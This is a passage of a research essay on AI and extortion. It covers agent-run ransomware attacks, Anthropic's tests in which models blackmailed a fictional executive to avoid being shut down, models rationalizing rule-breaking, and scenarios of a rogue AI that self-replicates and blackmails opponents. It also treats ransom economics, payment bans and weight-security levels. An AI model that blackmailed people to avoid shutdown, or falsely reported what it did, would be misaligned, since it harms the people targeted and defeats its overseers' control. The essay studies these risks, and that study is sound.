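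Nobody has identified the model either. According to Silicon Canals, Microsoft researcher Geoff McDonald theorizes that it was an open-weight model with its safety training removed. If he is right, the case is a small example of the harm that can follow when a developer publishes a model's weights. But the attack relied on old, well-known security flaws, so it is weak evidence of what a frontier model could do.

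The agent was much better at breaking in than at extortion. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it to anyone, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The agent claimed in its comments that it had copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence of this.

A victim doesn't know the key is lost when the ransom note arrives, so the demand could still work once. But if companies hear that AI agents often lose the key, they will have less reason to pay later ransoms, even to extortionists who would have kept their promises.

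### Ransomware for model files

JadePuffer returned later that month with better tools. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, links the two attacks by the email address victims were supposed to contact. This time the agent used ENCFORGE, a program that encrypts about 180 types of file, including model weights and training data. The program handles its keys properly, so the operator should be able to restore the files. According to the ransom note, the key will be deleted if the victim doesn't write within seven days.

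Clark estimates that a typical business would have to spend between $75,000 and $500,000 on computing and engineers' time to retrain one model it had adapted for its own use. A company could have several such models on the same machine, and ENCFORGE would encrypt them all at once. If it also encrypted the training data, the company would have to reconstruct that first. These figures are not costs that victims have paid, and JadePuffer may not have destroyed anyone's models. It broke into the same server as before, and Clark's mention of planted text suggests that the server was a decoy for recording attacks.

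Ignoring business lost in the meantime, a victim should pay no more than roughly the cost of retraining to get a model back. If retraining would cost $300,000 and the victim thinks there is a 60% chance that the extortionist will restore the files, paying is worth at most $180,000 (0.6 × $300,000). The limit would be far higher for a frontier model, but its developer is very unlikely to have only one copy.

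Backups remove most of this leverage. In Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure*, Clark recommends offline copies. Clark warns that a backup may be weeks or months out of date, which matters if a company is still training the model. A finished model doesn't change, though, so an old copy is as good as the original.

ENCFORGE can't send files anywhere, and Sysdig found no website where the operator could publish stolen data. As Mascellino points out, the threat is to destroy data, not publish it. In the hypothetical $20 million case, by contrast, the company fears publication, and a backup wouldn't help.

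### Does AI make targets more likely to pay?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. Three involve extortion. In one, criminals steal data and demand money for it. In the other two, one against small companies and one against large companies, they lock the company's files and also threaten to publish them.

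Murray and colleagues combined four estimates for each kind of attack: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first used past incidents and experts' advice to estimate these figures for attackers who get no real help from AI. They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had models that could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks.

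For one kind of attack, nine security experts made these estimates separately, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. Because this takes a lot of time, Murray and colleagues also used AI models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The AI models estimated similar probabilities to the human experts, but often gave lower estimates of how much AI would increase quantities such as the number of attackers.

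According to these calculations, the AI systems available at the time increased the damage in seven of the nine cases. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, because the estimates are so uncertain.

AI can make extortion more profitable even if victims are no more likely to pay. In an invented example, a gang attacks 50 companies a year, breaks into 10% of them and demands $200,000 from each victim, and 30% of victims pay. It collects $300,000 a year on average. If AI lets the gang attack 100 companies a year and break into 15% of them, it collects an average of $900,000, with the same 30% of victims paying.

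AI will probably have less effect on that 30%. A company's decision depends heavily on whether it has backups, how long it can stay closed and whether it trusts the extortionist, and AI doesn't directly change any of these. But more companies might pay if the extortionist used AI to set a demand they could afford, as Claude Code did with victims' financial accounts. AI could also write more frightening messages or negotiate with many victims at once.

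The estimates by Murray and colleagues can't settle this, because they are based on AI systems' performance on two sets of hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had no suitable test of the ability to manipulate people. Anthropic and Sysdig don't report how many victims paid. The best evidence would compare how often similar victims pay when people make demands with and without AI help, but investigators often can't tell whether AI was used.

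The number of attempts matters less in the theft of a frontier model. Only a few companies have such models, and an extortionist can't increase income by stealing the same one repeatedly. AI would help more with getting the weights than with publishing them.

### Models that blackmail people in tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would act against the company using them if they had a reason to. Each model played Alex, an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon.

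In the main version, Anthropic also instructed the model to serve American interests, while the fictional company was adopting a global outlook and planned to replace Alex with a system that shared it. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. Anthropic ran this version 100 times with each of 16 models from several developers. It then repeated the test without the conflict over goals, so the model faced only replacement by a better system with the same priorities.

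| Model | Blackmail rate: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate: replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. When Anthropic removed both the plan to replace the model and the conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone, so finding a secret was not enough by itself to lead them to blackmail.

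One objection is that Anthropic left the models few other choices. The emails implied that employees had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that nobody could overrule him in time. Anthropic had also repeatedly adjusted the scenario to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave. It accepts that real companies would usually offer more alternatives, and that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have encouraged the models to use everything they had read.

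Anthropic closed off the alternatives so that it could compare how often different models chose the same harmful act. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model will blackmail someone under pressure, but it can't measure how often models would do so in ordinary work. Anthropic says it knew of no real case and didn't expect such situations to be common.

The models may also have recognized the situation as a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the scenario was real before acting, and ran this version 500 times. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests that the artificial setting didn't cause the blackmail and may have reduced it. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect how it reaches a decision.

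The results are also stronger evidence about whether models make threats than about whether they carry them out. In the main test, Anthropic measured whether a model tried to use the affair as leverage, but not whether a real executive would have given in. If Johnson had refused, a model about to lose its access would have gained little by exposing him, but it would also have had little to lose. In a few runs, models skipped the threat and told Johnson's wife or colleagues about the affair. This was sabotage rather than extortion, because they didn't offer him a way to prevent the disclosure.

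### Newer evidence

All the models in Anthropic's test were available by mid-2025, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to the more capable models of 2026. Companies may have trained newer models to avoid this behavior, or newer models may be better at recognizing the test.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, provide newer evidence, but from a small open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They trained three versions of it to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and being honest, then ran Anthropic's test of harmful behavior in a fictional company. Two of the versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third took them about as often.

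Further training could also teach the models to break their rules. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded them for answering harmful requests that looked like mathematics problems. After this training, the rule-trained models gave harmful answers nearly as often as the original model did after the same training. They produced an argument that their rules didn't apply before 92% of these answers, for example that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

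A model might similarly rationalize a threat as a warning, or reason that its rule against blackmail doesn't cover emergencies. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test this directly, and a 2026 frontier model might behave very differently. But their results are a reason not to assume a written rule against extortion will be enough.

### An uncontrolled AI as the extortionist

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an AI agent without safeguards could copy the methods of rogue states if someone set it loose. North Korea has made billions of dollars by hacking and stealing cryptocurrency. A capable agent could do the same to pay for its plans, while spreading copies of itself across data centers. It could also break into cameras or private messages and use what it found to blackmail people who opposed it.

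This is a scenario, not a prediction from experiments. It assumes the agent can survive outside its developer's control, which AISI's self-replication tests left in doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that early attempts to release destructive agents, such as ChaosGPT, achieved nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were far more capable, but they made no demands.

An AI system would have a reason to extort people only if it needed their cooperation. One that depended on rented computers might threaten someone who was about to shut those computers down. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that uses robots to spread biological weapons and then runs its own infrastructure, and such a system would have little use for blackmail. The danger of extortion is therefore greatest from something like Turchin and Denkenberger's "young" AI, which is powerful enough to do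 serious harm but still needs people.

An AI system could also copy its own weights and threaten to publish them unless its developer gave it more freedom. But if it wanted as many copies of itself as possible to survive, it would benefit from publishing the weights whatever the developer did, so giving in would be unlikely to stop it. The same is true of activists who threaten to release a model because they think it should be public.

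*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains how AI systems could become better than people at making credible threats. Developers might let AI agents bind themselves to a course of action so that other agents can trust them to keep an agreement. The paper warns that an agent could use the same ability to commit itself to a threat. Human extortionists struggle to prove that they have set up an automatic release they can't cancel. An AI agent might be able to show the target a program that forces the agent to carry out the threat if the target refuses.

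Such a commitment would be fully credible only if people couldn't stop the agent. Owners who wanted their agents to bargain effectively would therefore have a reason to give up some control over them. The survey also warns of a "commitment race", in which each side rushes to commit first. If two agents committed to incompatible demands, both might have to carry out threats that neither would choose to carry out once the other had refused.

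Some early evidence on how AI agents respond to threats from each other comes from an experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), in which one agent used threats to try to get another to approve something. The agent used what the paper calls demonstrative punishment in 65% of these conversations and made threats with an explicit condition in 54%. Demonstrative punishment resembles the small first steps that Schelling thought could make a larger threat believable.

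Many of the threatened agents refused. They recognized the coercion in 80% of these refusals, and in 77% they said the threat did not affect their decision. Agents approved 943 requests after a threat, but nearly all of these approvals came either in the first reply or after the threatening agent had also argued its case. Only about three (0.3%) could have come from an agent that first refused and then gave in to threats alone.

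This doesn't prove that threats had no effect. An agent that approved a request in its first reply might have done so because of the threat but left that out of its explanation. The agents also had no money, reputation or family to protect. A company with an AI agent in charge of its security would still want to know whether the agent would pay an extortionist, or hand over a password, when refusing could cost the company millions.

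An AI extortionist may also be harder to deter than a human one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal its user gave it. The agent can't have criminal intent under current law, and it may be unclear whether anyone else is responsible. Krook proposes holding users liable for widely known risks even if they didn't intend the crime. That might make users more careful, but it wouldn't deter an agent that had already made a demand. The nearest equivalent to prison is shutting the agent down, which is a weak deterrent if the agent made the threat because it expected to be shut down anyway.

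The biggest gap in this evidence is how people would respond. In Anthropic's test the executive was fictional, and in *Inter-Agent Influence* the targets were other AI systems. A person might dismiss a threat from a machine as a malfunction, or might take it more seriously than one from a human because a machine seems less likely to back down. To find out, researchers could have volunteers play for real money against extortionists, some human and some AI, and vary whether the players know which they are facing. They would also have to let the AI systems choose whether to carry out their threats when players refuse.

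## Should the target pay?

Even if the company facing the $20 million demand believes the threat, it might do better to refuse. Payment would buy only the thieves' promise not to publish the model, which they could break the next day. The target can't be sure that paying will prevent the harm, which is called the assurance problem.

The problem is especially hard with files. A thief can prove he has a file by sending part of it, but even an honest thief can't prove he has deleted every copy. He could film himself deleting the model after copying it the day before. An accomplice may also have kept a copy, or another gang may have stolen one from him.

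Extortionists who plan to threaten other companies have some reason to keep their promises, because later targets may refuse to pay a gang known for breaking them. Thieves who expect to steal only one model have much less reason to keep theirs.

### The most a company should pay for itself

Let *L* be the company's loss if the thieves release the model, *q*₀ the chance of release if it refuses to pay, and *q*₁ the chance if it pays. Refusing costs the company *q*₀ × *L* on average. Paying a ransom *P* costs it *P* + *q*₁ × *L*. Paying is cheaper only if *P* is less than

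(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L*.

In the earlier example, the company thought there was an 80% chance that the thieves had a complete copy and, if so, a 30% chance that they would publish it. The chance of publication without payment, *q*₀, is therefore 24%. Suppose payment would reduce this to 10% and publication would cost the company $200 million. The most it should pay is then $28 million (0.14 × $200 million), so the demand for $20 million looks acceptable. If payment would only reduce the chance to 20%, the limit falls to $8 million. If the thief is an activist who would publish the model whether or not the company paid, the limit is zero.

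The company should also subtract what it expects to pay in later demands. Suppose each payment has a 50% chance of leading to another demand for $20 million, and the company pays every time. The later payments would cost it $20 million on average (half of $20 million, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on). That reduces the limit on the first payment from $28 million to $8 million, so the company should refuse. This calculation assumes that *q*₁ stays at 10%, which favors paying.

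A stolen model usually becomes less dangerous with time, whereas stolen personal data such as medical records can embarrass people for decades. In the earlier example, delaying the model's publication by three months cut the most damage it could add from $200 million to $50 million. Paying could therefore be worthwhile even if it only delays publication.

The company could take advantage of this by offering $5 million a month for four months instead of $20 million at once. The thieves would lose the remaining payments if they published early, and by the last payment they would have little left to threaten the company with. But the company still couldn't tell whether they had sold a copy. Installments also work badly if the model helps with biological weapons and nobody else is going to publish an equally capable one.

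### What other companies got for their money

In 2024, a gang called ALPHV locked the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims in the United States, and stole patient records, a combination known as double extortion. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in Bitcoin, in part for a promise not to release the records. ALPHV's leaders then apparently kept all the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack, and who said he still had the data. In April, a second group, RansomHub, demanded money for the same records and published samples. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the attack affected about 190 million people.

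PowerSchool, whose software stores records on millions of schoolchildren, paid a ransom after thieves stole some of them in December 2024. It said it had seen a video of the thieves deleting the data. In May 2025, somebody used data from the same theft to threaten individual school districts in the United States and Canada. A 19-year-old student later pleaded guilty to the original extortion.

The LockBit gang had a stronger reputation to protect than most, but it didn't delete all the data it had promised to delete. When police from several countries seized its servers in February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency reported that they held data from victims who had paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. The agency's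 finding doesn't show that the gang published or sold those victims' data, so it may still have kept some of it private.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026), the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them too. The software company Klue reportedly paid a group called Icarus in June 2026, but a second group turned out to have samples of the same data. James Finlay of Coveware told the Japanese site ASCII.jp that one victim had paid eight times.

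Payment can also fail to keep a theft secret. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes how a gang's leaked internal messages identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents out of the news. A developer that paid secretly to avoid alarming its customers would run the same risk.

A company can't work out *q*₁ from these cases, because broken promises make the news more often than kept ones. The cases do show that *q*₁ isn't close to zero, even when the gang has a reputation to lose. In a survey reported in Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, 69% of organizations that paid said they had been attacked more than once. But some of the later attacks may have had nothing to do with the payment, and companies that refused may have suffered repeat attacks too.

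### How many victims pay

Coveware advises extortion victims, and its quarterly figures cover only the incidents it works on. In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of its clients paid. Among clients whose attackers had only stolen data, the rate was 15%. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, the overall rate to just over 20%. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives Coveware's rates a year earlier as 23% overall and 19% for data theft alone.

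A stolen model is more like data theft without encryption, because the company can keep working and only wants to prevent publication. Extortionists seem to have had more success with this kind of theft in the past. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that almost 25% of victims paid in the first mass campaign of this kind, which the CL0P gang ran in 2021. Companies then knew less about what the thieves had taken and often thought paying would make the problem go away.

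Other counts give very different results. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that 28% of victims paid in 2025. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) describes a count by Ransomnews, which collects public reports of attacks. The security company Sophos (2026) gives the highest figure, for victims whose data attackers had encrypted.

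| Count | Which victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its clients, data theft only | 15% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | All its clients | 19% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Estimate for all ransomware victims | 28% |
| Ransomnews, January to August 2026 | Victims whose decision became public | Just under 9% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Victims with encrypted data | 48% |

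The Ransomnews figure is probably too low, because companies that pay have more reason to hide it than companies that refuse. Sophos leaves out victims whose attackers failed to encrypt anything, and those victims had less need to pay. The companies behind these figures also have commercial interests. Coveware's owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so it benefits if companies prepare for attacks and distrust extortionists' promises. Chainalysis and Sophos sell products for investigating or preventing such crimes.

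None of these counts includes the theft of a frontier model. A developer might be more willing to pay over a model it considered dangerous than a company would be over a lost customer list. Still, the figures show that extortionists usually fail to get money for a promise of silence.

### Companies that refused in public

The Japanese internet company GMO refused to pay in October 2026, after attackers broke into a cloud service that customers used for currency trading. IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom* reports that the attackers first asked for about $50 million. By October 27 they wanted $1 million and were threatening to publish customers' details every day at noon. GMO still refused, and the attackers posted what they said was customer data.

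GMO gave two reasons for refusing to pay. UA.News' *Hackers claim to have published GMO client data after ransom refusal* reports that GMO said payment wouldn't guarantee that the attackers would delete the data or stop misusing it. *GMO熊谷代表、涙の謝罪会見でも“熊谷節”さく裂* (林, 2026) reports that GMO's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, also said that criminals mainly want money and that he wouldn't encourage them. The first reason is about *q*₁, and the second is about future victims.

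*Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from the company's November 2 press conference, confirms that GMO refused to pay. GMO offered $1 million, the same amount as the attackers' reduced demand, for information leading to their arrest. It also promised to compensate customers for their losses and to pay every customer 5,000 yen (about $30).

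Accounts differ on whether the attackers carried out their other threat, to install ransomware. The Associated Press says GMO acknowledged that the attackers had deployed it, but TechRadar's *Japanese internet giant GMO tells customers to shut down and disconnect PCs* (2026) says none was found on customers' servers. It's too early to say whether refusing was cheaper than paying, since GMO is still counting its losses and some of the harm came from unauthorized trades before the deadline.

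Two other refusals in 2026 also led to publication. The Swiss train manufacturer Stadler Rail turned down a demand for $12.3 million, and the Everest gang published 201 gigabytes of its data. The state of Berlin refused to pay about $2.3 million, and the Rhysida gang published more than 5 terabytes, including citizens' personal information. Gangs that also extort other victims often publish after a refusal, probably to protect their reputations, so a company shouldn't assume that *q*₀ is low just because publication would earn the thieves nothing.

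### When strangers bear the harm

The $28 million limit applies only if the company itself would suffer the whole $200 million loss. In most versions of the hypothetical case, strangers would suffer much of it, through attacks on their hospitals, employers or bank accounts. If only $50 million of the loss fell on the company, and it considered only its own losses, it should pay at most $7 million (0.14 × $50 million), and less once it accounted for repeat demands. It would refuse to pay $20 million, even though paying would prevent $28 million of expected harm in total.

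Extortion over a stolen model differs from ordinary data extortion, where the company usually expects lawsuits, fines and lost customers if the data comes out. People hurt by a stolen model might never know which model the criminals used, so they would struggle to hold the developer responsible. The developer's directors may care about the public anyway, or fear what a government would do to them if they refused to pay. But a company that pays to protect the public shows extortionists that it will give in to threats against the public.

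The company might also ignore the harm that paying can do. The ransom can fund further crimes, and news of it can lead other people to steal models. It could also pay for the computing power the thieves need to run the model they promised to delete. Most of this harm would again fall on other people, including other developers. A selfish company may therefore refuse to pay when paying would protect the public, or pay when doing so would put the public in more danger.

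With the same figures, paying $20 million to prevent $28 million of expected harm leaves a net benefit of $8 million. If each further extortion that the payment encourages also ends in a $20 million ransom and a 10% chance of $200 million in damage, each one costs an expected $40 million. Paying therefore does more harm than good if it leads to more than one further extortion for every five payments (8 ÷ 40 = 0.2).

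Now suppose the model could help somebody cause a pandemic, and publication would cause $100 billion of harm. Paying the $20 million ransom would prevent $14 billion of expected harm, and even a payment that reduced the chance of release by one percentage point would prevent $1 billion. Paying might also give the developer time to help governments prepare or help the police find the thieves. This is the best case for paying, and a rule against ever paying looks hard to defend if it means accepting a much higher chance of mass death.

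But each further extortion would now also carry a 10% chance of $100 billion in damage, or about $10 billion in expected harm. Higher stakes make payment easier to justify, but paying would still do more harm than good if it led to more than about 1.4 further extortions ($14 billion ÷ $10 billion).

Hoaxers can also exploit the argument that a possible catastrophe justifies paying, as the letter about a nuclear bomb in Boston showed. A promise not to publish a pandemic-capable model would have to hold for years, during which the thieves could come back for more money or lose control of their copy. The case for paying is therefore strongest when the target has a definite way to use the delay and good evidence that the thieves have the whole model. Without both, refusing seems wiser even when the threatened harm is enormous.

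### Do refusal policies deter extortionists?

A company or government might refuse a demand, even if refusing does great harm, because it expects the refusal to prevent further demands. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from kidnappings by terrorists and other armed groups, where some governments pay and others say they never will.

*Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compared kidnappings over time in three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Using a statistical model, it estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiations led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. The finding supports refusal, but the study couldn't assign concessions at random, and a terrorist group that was growing stronger might both win more concessions and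 kidnap more people.

In *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017) studied almost 1,200 Westerners kidnapped by militants and pirates since 2001 and found no clear sign that kidnappers chose more victims from countries that pay. Refusing to pay did seem to lead to more deaths. Jihadist groups freed about four in five of their European hostages but only one in four Americans. Some of these groups may have killed Americans for political reasons that a ransom wouldn't have changed, so the difference may exaggerate the effect of the American policy of refusing to pay. In a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) found little convincing evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappings of Americans.

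These findings are compatible. Ransoms may encourage kidnapping in general, while one country's refusal does little to protect its own citizens because kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can reach. In that case, refusal would deter kidnappers only if most of the countries whose citizens they might seize refused to pay.

In 1991, Italy passed a law requiring the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim's family so that the family couldn't pay a ransom. Kidnappings for ransom became rare in the following years, but they had already fallen well below their late-1970s peak, and the police had become better at catching the gangs. Families also found ways around the freeze. The law may have helped, but we can't tell from the decline alone how much.

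Only a few developers have frontier models, so thieves who want one have to choose their target deliberately. If all of those developers credibly refused to pay, an extortionist would have almost no other targets. A joint policy of refusal should therefore deter model extortion better than one country's refusal to pay ransoms deters kidnapping. But it wouldn't deter thieves who mainly wanted to use the model or sell it to a government, and any developer that faced a real demand would be tempted to break the policy.

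Announcing a refusal publicly makes it harder to abandon. When the ShinyHunters gang tried to extort the payment company Checkout.com in November 2025, the company announced that it wouldn't pay. According to TechRadar's *Hacked company CTO refuses to pay ransom demand* (2025), it promised to donate the ransom amount to two universities for research on cybercrime. After that, a secret payment would have risked serious embarrassment. But a company can refuse publicly only after it has received a demand, and one facing a more frightening threat might stay quiet.

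### Payment bans and sanctions

A legal ban can make a refusal more credible, because directors who face penalties for paying are less likely to give in. On December 3, 2026, the British government announced a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure providers. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) mentions schools, councils and hospitals. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will cover extortion based only on stolen data, with fines for organizations that break it.

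The ban isn't law yet, although DCOD wrote in September as if it were. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* says the government intends to put the ban in the National Security Bill but has given no timetable. The government's examples of infrastructure are power stations and transport hubs, so a private AI developer may well fall outside the ban. The ban would also have to cover threats to publish stolen model weights, which are a different kind of data from the personal records that most victims lose.

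Critics doubt that the ban will deter many attacks. Help Net Security reports that some participants in a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a British defence think tank, thought most attackers were opportunists who didn't single out the UK. British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world total, so gangs could lose every UK ransom and still have plenty of income. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT expects gangs to turn to organizations the ban doesn't cover, and warns that the ban could criminalize desperate victims.

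A ban on payment would be hardest to enforce when the threat was catastrophic. If thieves could show that they had a model capable of helping to cause a pandemic, ministers might want to make an exception, and extortionists would expect them to. An exception for the worst threats would encourage extortionists to make them, but without one, ministers would have to forbid payment even when many lives might be at risk.

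The United States has no general federal ban on paying ransoms. North Carolina and Florida forbid their state agencies and local governments to pay. Federal sanctions also forbid payments to listed people and groups, including some ransomware gangs. The US Treasury warned in 2021 that it can penalize a company for paying a sanctioned party even if the company didn't know who was behind the demand. It said it would normally refuse permission to pay, but would be more lenient if the company promptly reported to the police. Britain also forbids payments to people on its sanctions list.

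These rules could matter a great deal in a model theft, because the thieves may be working for a sanctioned government such as North Korea's. A developer that can't identify the thieves can't know whether paying them would be legal. That uncertainty is a reason to refuse, but it also gives a company that pays anyway a reason to hide the payment.

In 2023, almost 50 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group started by the United States, endorsed a statement that institutions under their national governments' authority shouldn't pay ransomware demands. The statement carries no penalties and doesn't cover private companies. It would be relevant if thieves demanded money from a government by threatening to release a model, but it wouldn't stop the developer from paying instead.

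### Making a threat harmless

Under all of these policies, a target that refuses is still exposed to the harm. Another proposal, surrogate goals, is meant to prevent the harm when an AI agent represents the target. The agent's owner gives it an extra goal, so that it treats a harmless substitute threat as seriously as the real one. If an extortionist then makes the substitute threat and the agent refuses, carrying it out hurts nobody except perhaps the extortionist.

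*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make Bob's agent give in. If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

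The substitute works only if Alice believes the agent treats both threats alike. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if someone ignored the substitute and made the original threat anyway.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond in the same way to an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, each containing both threats, then filtered and corrected them by hand. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, had to give in or refuse. The researchers usually sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

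They compared four methods. The simplest was to instruct the model to adopt the surrogate goal. The second was to train GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three steps, in which a model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. The fourth added training for the rewriting step.

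Training on the desired responses and the three-step method both worked well, and the simple instruction did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' behavior by at most about 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The trained models' behavior changed by about 9%, which suggests that some of them had learned to give weight to whether money burns, even without a threat.

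All of the models in the experiment were old by 2026, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step results covered only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Some models had initially refused every threat or given in to pointless ones, so the researchers adjusted the instructions to get more varied behavior. No extortionist took part, so the results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a real extortionist would believe this and choose the harmless one.

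Surrogate goals are a poor fit for stolen model weights. A developer could try to treat publishing a harmless file as the substitute for publishing the weights, but then anyone could make the threat without stealing anything. It could require the thieves to prove that they have the model before it takes the threat seriously, but they would still have the real weights after publishing the harmless file and could threaten to release those next. Surrogate goals look more useful for threats between AI agents, where the harm ends once the extortionist has spent the money.

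## Can developers keep such systems out of an extortionist's hands?

If a developer keeps a gang from stealing a model's weights, the gang can't publish them, and the developer never has to judge whether it would carry out its threat or keep its promises. Good security also helps against hoaxers, because a developer with reliable records of who has accessed the weights can dismiss a false claim more confidently.

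### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) proposed a scale for this kind of protection, which Anthropic and others still use. Each level describes the security a developer needs to stop one class of attacker and everyone weaker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed with each.

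| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individuals, and capable gangs with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Famous gangs, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | Many intelligence agencies |
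| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | The few targets such a state cares about most |

SL3 is probably the most important level for preventing extortion, because criminals and insiders are more likely than states to demand money. TeamPCP doesn't seem to have singled out Mistral, so its attack was closer to the kind SL2 should stop.

The scale is more than two years old, and RAND warned that some attacks could become much easier over time. If AI agents let an ordinary gang find flaws that only state hackers could find in 2024, SL3 defences will stop fewer gangs than RAND expected.

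### Where the developers stand

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of safeguards called ASL-3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers ASL-3 should stop, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. As written, this list is close to SL3. But Anthropic excludes what it calls sophisticated insiders, and it's hard to tell how many people that exclusion covers.

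Anthropic says developers would probably need roughly SL4 security for models that could fully automate AI research, or that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It recommends this level for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it, saying it can't commit to doing so alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company thinks it might fall behind competitors that didn't take the same precautions, and that this would make AI less safe.

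OpenAI's security is harder to place on RAND's scale. In August, the company concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have critical hacking abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models, along with restricted network access and more monitoring, but didn't mention a RAND level. OpenAI has also said its security program guards against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, but such a program might stop only the weaker attackers.

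The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some other developers commit to protecting their model weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and outsiders have little way to check them. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its security goals, sensibly omits some details to avoid helping attackers, but as a result readers can't confirm that the company has reached SL3.

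### Making a theft harder

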